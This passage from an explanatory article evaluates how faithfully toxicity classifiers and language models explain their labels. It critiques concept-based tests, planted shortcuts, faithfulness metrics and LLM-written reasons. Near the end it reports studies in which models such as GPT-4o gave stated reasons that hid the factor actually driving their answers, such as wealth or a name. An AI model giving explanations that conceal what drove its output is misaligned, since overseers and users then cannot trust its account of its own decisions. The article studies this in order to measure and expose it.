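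The toxicity result is less convincing than it looks. By the last layer, a classifier has largely sorted texts by label. For film reviews, 95% of RoBERTa's clusters came almost entirely from either positive or negative reviews. If the toxicity clusters are similar, subtracting one removes "toxic" along with whatever more specific concept it represents. Subtracting a cluster of threats might then change the same labels as subtracting a cluster of insults.

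The random vector is too weak a comparison to rule this out. RoBERTa's final representation has 768 dimensions, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one that separates toxic from harmless texts, and subtracting it would hardly affect the label. Subtracting a different cluster with the same label would be a better comparison. If removing "threat" changed the labels of insulting comments as often as removing "insult" did, we could not tell from the test which concept the classifier used.

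Subtraction can also produce representations unlike any the classifier has seen. If the classifier then gave almost every text the same label, about half of the labels in a balanced dataset would change for that reason alone.

### Retraining without the listed words

Garg and colleagues changed the training data instead. They wanted to know whether their classifier relied too much on certain toxic words, and whether it would still do so if it was also trained on toxic sentences without those words.

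Garg and colleagues gave a language model each of the classifier's 232 mistakes and asked which words had caused it. This produced 786 different words, which the language model sorted into eight groups. For the first group, the researchers generated 1,000 toxic sentences that contained none of its words. They added these to 4,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, then retrained the classifier and tested it on 200 comments from another dataset.

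| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments flagged | 9 of 104 | 15 of 104 |
| Toxic comments missed | 9 of 96 | 9 of 96 |
| Total errors | 18 | 24 |
| F1 | 90.98% | 87.99% |

The paper states that the extra sentences reduced the number of mistakes, but its figures show an increase from 18 to 24. In a separate cross-validation, F1 also fell slightly, from 85.60% to 84.37%. Garg and colleagues found three harmless comments that the classifier had flagged before but now labelled correctly, including "Damn it feels great to see a good Bulls team". If these were among the original nine errors, the classifier must have flagged at least nine other harmless comments for the first time.

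The main weakness of this test is how Garg and colleagues chose the words. The language model was given only the text and the wrong label, not the classifier's calculations, so it could only pick words that seemed likely to cause a mistake. The list is therefore a plausible explanation of the errors, but the test needs a faithful one. Garg and colleagues could have deleted each word in turn and checked whether the classifier then labelled the text correctly.

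Besides changing the vocabulary, the new sentences raised the share of toxic examples in the training data from 50% to 60%, which could by itself make a classifier flag more harmless comments. Adding 1,000 toxic sentences that did contain the listed words would have provided a fair comparison.

The test also provides little evidence about concepts. Generated sentences such as "I've seen better work from a kindergartener" avoid the listed words but are still insults. Garg and colleagues conclude from the errors that the classifier still relied too much on toxic concepts, but they don't report new Concept Gradients to support this. Even a better-designed retraining test would measure the new classifier, which may rely on different concepts from the original.

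### Planted shortcuts

In all of these studies, the researchers didn't know in advance what the classifier relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem with a **planted shortcut**, a misleading cue they build into the training data so that they know what the classifier relies on.

Kim and colleagues tested this with images of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption naming the object. They trained some models to rely on the captions and others to rely on the objects by adding different amounts of noise. They checked which cue a model used by measuring its accuracy with only one of the two present.

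Kim and colleagues then showed 50 people saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to a model, for one model that used captions and one that used objects. Yeh and colleagues report that only 52% of participants correctly identified which cue a model used, about as many as if they had guessed, but that participants were almost always right with TCAV scores. Kim and colleagues, however, describe testing people only on the saliency maps and comparing the TCAV scores with the known answer. The safer conclusion is that TCAV identified the planted cue and that people couldn't identify it from saliency maps.

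Researchers could use the same design for toxicity. They might add "Kind regards" to most of the toxic comments in a training set and to few of the harmless ones, then confirm that the classifier's labels change when the phrase is added or removed. An explanation method that still listed "insult" for every flagged comment would fail the test.

Passing this test shows that a method can find this kind of shortcut, but it might still miss a subtler one, such as a writing style typical of a dialect. Kim and colleagues also knew to test for captions because they had added them themselves, whereas an engineer with an ordinary classifier may never think of the right concept to test.

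### Edits that change more than one concept

Editing the text is the most direct way to test dependence, but it's hard to change only one concept. Deleting the second sentence of the comment about Amira would remove the identity attack, but also most of the insult and half of the text. If the toxicity score then fell, we couldn't tell which of these changes caused it.

*Towards Procedural Fairness* discusses the same problem with the examples used to define concepts. Photos of men and women, for instance, also differ in age and race. The study's short template sentences avoid most such differences, but real comments rarely consist only of a sentence like "They are terrible".

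Several small edits can separate the possibilities better than one large edit. Suppose the classifier gave these scores to four versions of the comment about Amira:

| Version | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 |
| "her country" becomes "her department" | 0.81 |
| "Amira" becomes "Emma" | 0.22 |
| Both changes | 0.19 |

Changing "country" to "department" removes the identity attack but keeps the insult, and it hardly affects the score. Changing the name has a large effect. Calling the employee Emma may also change which country readers imagine, but the name makes just as much difference in the version that doesn't mention a country, so the classifier probably responds to the name itself. The researchers should repeat the test with other names and comments before they attribute the effect to foreign names in general.

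### Hidden information in bottleneck scores

With a concept bottleneck model, researchers can change a concept's score directly instead of editing the text. If setting the "insult" score to zero changes the label from toxic to harmless, the label depends on that score. But the score may contain information about something other than insults.

Suppose every insulting comment gets an "insult" score of 0.93 if it contains an identity term and 0.90 if it doesn't. Both scores seem to mean "definitely an insult". The model could nevertheless calculate its label as

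P(toxic) = sigmoid(200 × (insult score − 0.915))

This gives a probability of 0.95 for insults with an identity term and 0.05 for insults without one. The identity term decides the label, even though "insult" is the only concept in the model. Setting the score to zero would suggest that the model depends on insults.

Researchers can check for hidden information in the concept scores by rounding each score to 0 or 1. In this example, all insulting comments would then get the same label. If the model's labels changed sharply, that would show it had relied on small differences between scores. Researchers can also change the identity term in the text, keep the insult the same, and check whether the "insult" score changes.

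Hidden information also affects tests of whether a whole set of concepts is sufficient. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this purpose:

Completeness = (*a*c − *a*r) / (*a*m − *a*r)

Here *a*m is the accuracy of the full model, *a*c is the best accuracy achievable from the concept scores alone, and *a*r is the accuracy of random guessing. If these are 90%, 80% and 50%, completeness is 0.75. A low value means the model uses something the concepts don't cover, which researchers can't learn from a TCAV score.

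A high completeness value is harder to interpret. If a representation has 768 dimensions, the scores for any 768 independent directions preserve all of its information, so completeness would be 1 even if the directions were random and meant nothing.

### Why the tests disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that common measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper covers importance scores and highlighted words, but the same can happen with concepts.

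A hypothetical classifier starts every comment at a toxicity score of 0.1. It adds 0.7 if the comment contains an insult, an identity attack or both, and another 0.1 for profanity. A comment with all three concepts scores 0.9. One explanation of that score cites "insult" and another cites "profanity".

| Cited concept | Score without this concept | Score with only this concept |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.9 | 0.8 |
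| Profanity | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Comprehensiveness, one of the ERASER measures, ranks "profanity" above "insult", because removing the profanity lowers the score by 0.1 while removing the insult changes nothing. ERASER's sufficiency measure ranks "insult" higher, because the insult alone almost reproduces the original score. Removing the insult has no effect only because the identity attack keeps the score high. Removing both would lower the score to 0.2.

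Shanklin and colleagues argue that such conflicts arise because "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. An explanation that cites "insult" might mean that the comment would be harmless without the insult, or that the insult was enough to make it toxic. In this example, the first claim is false and the second is true. Measures also differ in which altered inputs they compare and how they combine the results. Shanklin and colleagues compare eight measures on these points and conclude that researchers should choose the one that fits the explanation's purpose, since no measure is correct for every use.

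Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. One purpose of these notices is to help applicants improve or correct their applications, which is a reason to name the factors that would make a large difference if corrected. But if either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time assigns no importance to either.

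A user who wants to rewrite a removed comment needs to know which concepts to remove, alone or together, so that the classifier no longer labels it toxic. An engineer who worries that the classifier flags every mention of disgust needs a test of sufficiency, like the one Nejadgholi and colleagues ran. Researchers should decide which claim to test before they see the results, or they could pick whichever measure makes the explanation look best.

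### Reading agreement and dependence together

Once researchers have tested dependence, they can combine the result with the explanation's agreement with annotators. Neither measure has a universal threshold for "high". Researchers can compare the agreement score to the human ceiling, which is how well annotators agree with each other, and to a shuffled baseline. To judge dependence, they can compare the effect of changing the concept to the effect of similar-sized edits that leave it unchanged.

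| | High dependence | Low dependence |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement** | The classifier uses a reason that people accept. Keep the explanation, and check that the classifier doesn't treat the concept as sufficient. | The explanation is plausible but probably unfaithful. Don't present it as the classifier's reason, and look for what the classifier did use. |
| **Low agreement** | The explanation is probably faithful and may have found a fault. Keep it, and investigate the classifier and its training data. | The explanation has little support. Try another method, and don't draw conclusions about the classifier from it. |

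High agreement with high dependence is the best result, but the classifier can still have faults. Annotators might reasonably cite negative descriptions of a group as a reason to call a comment toxic, and TweetEval clearly responds to them, but it can't distinguish hateful sentences from those that object to hate.

When agreement is high but dependence is low, developers should first check whether another concept could be keeping the label the same, as the identity attack did in the last example. If removing the concepts together doesn't change the label either, the explanation probably describes the text rather than the classifier.

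When the classifier depends heavily on a concept but agreement with annotators is low, the classifier may not be at fault. Annotators may have missed a good reason or had no box to tick for it, so developers should show them the concept and ask whether they accept it as a reason. If they reject it, the classifier needs changing rather than the explanation.

When both are low, the explanation method may have failed, or the concept may have a misleading name. The test of dependence may also have been too weak, for example if an edit left traces of the concept in the text.

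One comment can produce several of these results. With the invented scores above, "identity attack" has high agreement but low dependence, because two annotators ticked it but removing it barely lowered the score. The name "Amira" has high dependence, but no annotator would give it as a reason. A developer who looked only at agreement might be satisfied with "identity attack" and never test the name.

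## Toxicity reasons that language models state in words

Developers who use a language model as a toxicity classifier can ask it why it labelled a comment toxic. For the comment about Amira, the answer might be that "it stereotypes people from her country" and "it pretends to praise her while belittling her". Annotators 1 and 2 wrote almost the same thing. But the model generates these sentences in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe what led it to the label.

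### From sentences to concepts

To compare written reasons with the reasons annotators ticked, researchers have to separate the label from the written reasons and then assign each reason to a concept. They can do most of the separating through the prompt. In *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) told language models to state their decision first and then give numbered reasons, so that a program could split the answer.

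The number of reasons a model lists can differ from the number of concepts they contain. In one example, a small Llama model gave three reasons for calling a sentence about Chinese people toxic: racial profiling, an exclusionary tone and a lack of respect. All three concern the same stereotype, and a coder would probably put them all under "identity attack". A single reason can also contain two concepts, as in "it threatens and insults her".

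When a model calls a text harmless, its reasons often name things the text doesn't contain, such as "Lack of Personal Attacks". A program that searched for concept names would wrongly record "personal attack" as a cited concept.

A second language model can do the coding. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, had GPT-4o read other models' explanations and identify the concepts each explanation presented as influential. Models often give different reasons when asked the same question again, so the researchers collected many answers and calculated how often each concept came up. For example, when GPT-3.5 compared two candidates for a nursing job, 85% of its explanations mentioned their traits or skills, 62% mentioned their age, and none mentioned their gender. GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes, so people should check a sample of its coding.

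### Why written reasons persuade people

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3 explain why each of 100 HateXplain tweets was hateful and, separately, why it was not. They recruited 2,400 people in the United States to rate the tweets and the explanations. The prompts supplied the labels, so GPT-3 was not explaining its own classifications.

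Participants still rated many of GPT-3's explanations favourably. On a scale from 1 to 5, the short explanations of why hateful tweets were hateful averaged 3.85 for fluency, 3.70 for soundness and 3.60 for persuasiveness. Explanations of why these tweets were harmless averaged only 2.33 for persuasiveness. They also scored lower for fluency (3.04), although that rating was supposed to cover only grammar and structure. Participants may have marked down the writing because they disagreed with the conclusion, or GPT-3 may have written worse when it had to defend a wrong label.

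The explanations also changed how people judged the tweets. Without an explanation, participants gave the non-hateful tweets an average hatefulness rating of 3.16 out of 5. The average rose to 3.64 after they read why the tweets were hateful and fell to 2.73 after they read why they weren't. Wang and colleagues report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. Some of these changes were probably due to chance, because different people took part in each round and only three rated each tweet. When participants saw both short explanations side by side, the average ratings stayed within 0.02 of those given without an explanation.

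Fluent reasons tend to score well because people can rate only what they see, such as a text's grammar, relevance and logic. For example, *Chain of Explanation* (2022) defines "informativeness" as how relevant an explanation is to why readers should consider a tweet hateful, so the rating doesn't measure what a model relied on. Language models are also good at writing fluent reasons, partly because their training favours such text, as Agarwal and colleagues argue.

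In *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023), participants preferred ChatGPT's explanations of implicit hate to human-written ones for both informativeness and clarity. These preferences reflect the quality of ChatGPT's writing and don't show how it detects hate.

A persuasive explanation may not be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people achieve their goal, as separate from plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation that persuades a moderator to remove a harmless tweet is plausible to that moderator but worse than no explanation.

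### Language models as judges of explanations

Human ratings are expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to rate explanations instead. *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 300 human-written explanations, including 100 of implicit hate. Three trained research assistants rated each explanation for informativeness and clarity from 1 to 7. Their ratings cost $450, compared with $2 for ChatGPT's.

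The table shows ChatGPT's F1 scores for the explanations of implicit hate, next to those of a baseline that always chose the most common category.

| Scale | Informativeness | Baseline | Clarity | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Low, moderate or high | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 1 to 7 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT matches human ratings better on coarser scales, but on the two-point scale it did no better than answering "high" every time, because the assistants had rated nearly all the explanations highly. On the seven-point scale, it gave the exact score much more often than the baseline, but its typical error was slightly larger.

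Correlations can also overstate how closely a judge agrees with people. If people rate three explanations 4, 5 and 6 and the judge rates them 2, 3 and 4, the correlation is perfect even though the judge never gives the same score as people do. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) notes that earlier studies of language models as judges of counterspeech mostly report correlations rather than chance-corrected agreement.

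The choice of prompt, scale and model also affects a judge's ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 240 judge designs for rating the sentiment or toxicity of sentences, and 67% of the designs gave ratings that differed significantly from people's. Combining three judges that used different models reduced the average deviation for toxicity by 35%. These judges rated the sentences themselves, so the results may not apply to ratings of explanations.

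Even a judge that matched people perfectly would measure only plausibility, since it can't see the classifier's calculations either.

### The stages of Argument-Based Consistency

Argument-Based Consistency, a measure from Mothilal and colleagues, treats an explanation as an argument for a label and tests whether the model responds consistently with that argument. It doesn't use human ratings of the explanations. Its criteria come from informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies everyday arguments.

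In the first stage, the researchers ask the model whether a text is toxic and tell it to give reasons that are "non-redundant and jointly sufficient to justify your decision".

In the second stage, the model receives the text with its label and all of its reasons, and must say whether any additional reason is required. One prompt covers reasons in the text itself, and another covers reasons that depend on outside information. Ideally, the model answers no to both.

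The third stage depends on the label. If the model labelled the text toxic, the researchers show it one reason at a time and ask whether it needs another. It should answer no, because they assume each reason is enough on its own. If the model labelled the text harmless, they leave out one reason at a time and ask the same question. It should answer yes, because a text is harmless only if it has none of the possible faults.

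For the comment about Amira, the first prompt would include both reasons, the stereotype and the fake praise, and later prompts would include each reason alone. Every prompt starts a new conversation, so the model has no record of having written the reasons.

### Confidence and the six metrics

The metrics combine similarity in meaning with the model's confidence in what it writes. To estimate confidence, the researchers use a method that Duan and colleagues introduced in 2023:

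Uncertainty = Σ *w*ᵢ × (−ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to word (or word-piece) *i* when generating it. Words whose removal would change the meaning more have a larger weight *w*ᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Lower uncertainty means higher confidence.

Suppose the model writes "It insults Amira", and the three words have weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The uncertainty is 0.20. If the probability of "insults" were only 0.3, the uncertainty would rise to 0.86. The same proportional drop in the probability of "It" would raise the uncertainty much less.

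Each stage of the test has two metrics:

- **SoS** is high if the model is confident in its original reasons and they are close in meaning to the text.
- **DiS** is high if those reasons differ from one another and the model is confident in them.
- **UII** is high if the model confidently adds new reasons from the text in the second stage, which is undesirable.
- **UEI** is the same for reasons that depend on outside information.
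- **RS** is high if the model treats each reason for a toxic label as enough.
- **RN** is high if the model notices that something is missing when one reason for a harmless label is left out.

RS is roughly *C* × (1 − *I*), where *C* is the model's confidence in its answer that one reason is enough, and *I* is how much new information it then adds. If *C* is 0.8, RS is 0.8 when the model adds nothing new and 0.4 when *I* is 0.5.

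### Results for four models

The study tested three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Ministral-8B, all released in 2024. It used 1,024 texts from each of five datasets: Civil Comments, HateXplain, RealToxicityPrompts, ImplicitToxicity and ToxiGen. Most of the texts were toxic. These are the average scores for Civil Comments:

| | Better if | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Llama-70B | Ministral-8B |
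|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoS | high | 0.591 | 0.559 | 0.701 | 0.544 |
| DiS | high | 0.303 | 0.308 | 0.371 | 0.301 |
| UII | low | 0.544 | 0.531 | 0.634 | 0.508 |
| UEI | low | 0.547 | 0.550 | 0.629 | 0.520 |
| RS | high | 0.044 | 0.339 | 0.085 | 0.035 |
| RN | high | 0.056 | 0.107 | 0.047 | 0.326 |

The UII and UEI averages cover only the texts for which a model added reasons. Llama-70B's averages, which seem to be the worst on both measures, are therefore based on 49 texts in the UII test and 64 in the UEI test, whereas Ministral-8B's cover nearly all the texts.

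Llama-70B nearly always upheld its full set of reasons, but rarely accepted a single reason as enough:

| Dataset | All reasons enough (text only) | All reasons enough (outside information) | Single reason enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 89% | 90% | 16% |
| HateXplain | 96% | 95% | 26% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 97% | 94% | 30% |
| ImplicitToxicity | 94% | 90% | 8% |
| ToxiGen | 98% | 94% | 18% |

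Llama-8B accepted single reasons far more often, between 73% and 81% of the time. But its second-stage answers were inconsistent, often describing its reasons as enough while adding more for at least 80% of texts.

When asked about a single reason, the other two models often gave irrelevant answers (60% to 75% of the time for Llama-3B and 51% to 61% for Ministral-8B). Many of these answers just repeated that the text was toxic. The models' low RS scores may therefore reflect trouble following instructions more than a view about toxicity.

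Ministral-8B has the highest RN, but Mothilal and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to output requests for more reasons whatever the label. Some RN scores also cover very few texts, because the metric applies only when a model labels a text harmless. Ministral-8B's score for HateXplain, for example, is based on two posts.

### Whether one reason has to be enough

The paper argues that a single reason should be enough to count a comment as toxic, because if several were required, a clear threat could pass as harmless when it contained no insult. This is a good argument for threats, but weaker reasons, such as a sarcastic tone, may contribute to a comment's toxicity without being enough by themselves.

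The problem appears in one of the paper's examples. A model gave the reason that explicit language alone didn't justify calling a post toxic, and this reason received an RS of 0.04. Yet the paper praises the reasons Llama-70B gave for classifying a sentence about Indiana Jones as harmless despite its mild profanity. If profanity can occur in a harmless text, it is correct that profanity alone isn't always enough to make a text toxic.

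Llama-70B's answers also don't contradict each other, so its low RS is a failure only if we accept the paper's rule. The first prompt asks for reasons that are enough *together* and don't repeat one another. A model could follow this instruction by giving two weak reasons, then correctly say that the two are enough together but neither is enough alone.

The wording of the question may also have lowered the scores. "Is any additional reason required" could mean either that the argument fails without another reason or that another reason would strengthen it. The paper suggests that models confuse the two meanings.

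### What the scores establish

A model can be confident in its reasons without reasoning well. It might assign high probabilities to a stock sentence such as "This comment uses demeaning language" because its training data contained many similar sentences. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics measure internal consistency, not whether the label is correct or the reasons are acceptable. For example, Ministral-8B called a text describing science as "a male endeavor" harmless, partly because the text discusses "a scientific idea". Many people would reject that reason, but the metrics don't penalise a model for giving it.

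To check whether the metrics respond to deliberate changes, the researchers swapped reasons between texts and halved the confidence of every swapped reason. For Llama-70B on ImplicitToxicity, this lowered SoS by 17% and DiS by 22%. However, halving the confidence would have lowered both scores even if the new reasons had fitted perfectly.

The paper also acknowledges that the metrics haven't been validated against an outside standard, because no suitable annotations exist. Annotators could provide part of that standard by saying whether each reason would be enough on its own to label the text toxic. Their answers would show whether people follow the rule that the models broke.

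The first version of the paper called the measure "Human-Aligned Faithfulness", although no annotators took part. The "human" was an imaginary rational person reasoning under ideal conditions, and "faithfulness" meant resemblance to that person's reasoning. Argument-Based Consistency is a better name. The measure can show that a model's answers contradict each other, or that they call for more reasons after an earlier answer indicated there were enough, but not that the stated reasons led to the label, because the researchers never change the text. If a model flagged the comment about Amira because of her name, its answers could still support "it stereotypes people from her country" in every prompt.

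### Comparing stated concepts with their effects

Matton and colleagues use GPT-4o to list the concepts in each question and write new versions that each remove or replace one concept. They collect 50 answers to each version from the model they are testing, then calculate two numbers for each concept.

The causal effect is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. If *P* is the distribution of answers to the original question and *P*′ the distribution after the change, it is

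Causal effect = Σ *P*′ ln(*P*′ / *P*)

averaged over all the changes to that concept. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as influential. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two numbers across all the concepts in a question, so it is high if the model most often cites the concepts that matter most.

Suppose a language model calls the comment about Amira toxic 90% of the time:

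| Change | Toxic labels after the change | Causal effect | Explanations that cite the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the stereotype | 85% | 0.01 | 90% |
| Remove the fake praise | 80% | 0.04 | 60% |
| Replace "Amira" with "Emma" | 50% | 0.51 | 0% |

The correlation is −0.96. All three annotators might accept the model's explanations, but the model never mentions the concept that affects its label most.

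One test used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and the other used 30 medical exam questions, so neither involved toxicity labelling. To get more stable estimates from so few questions, the researchers used a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size. The table gives the faithfulness scores with 90% credible intervals.

| | Social bias | Medical questions |
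|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

GPT-3.5 scores highest on both tasks, but the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the ranking. All three models are old, so newer ones may do better or worse.

One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked who was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help.

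Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the model to avoid such judgements about social groups. Similarly, a toxicity classifier might flag a comment because it mentions a religion, but give the comment's "disrespectful tone" as the reason.

A high score doesn't rule out a serious fault. GPT-3.5's explanations hid the influence of social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, and hiding social bias may be worse than hiding the influence of safety training. Correlation also ignores the size of the effects, so if every concept had a tiny effect, a model could still score well as long as its explanations mentioned the concepts with the largest effects most often.

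The method also has trouble with comments with several faults that are each enough for a toxic label, as in the earlier example of an insult and an identity attack. Every concept then has a causal effect of zero, so the correlation is undefined even if the model's explanations are accurate. Matton and colleagues suggest that future work change several related concepts at once.

Researchers can also have the model propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests this with ten open models on sentiment and inference tasks. Each model edits a text to change the label it gives that text, and the researchers check whether the label changes. They separately measure how small the edit is and how well it overlaps with the words people highlighted. For the comment about Amira, a model might delete the sentence about her country. If it still labelled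 the rest toxic, the edit would have failed, even if it closely matched the annotators' highlights.
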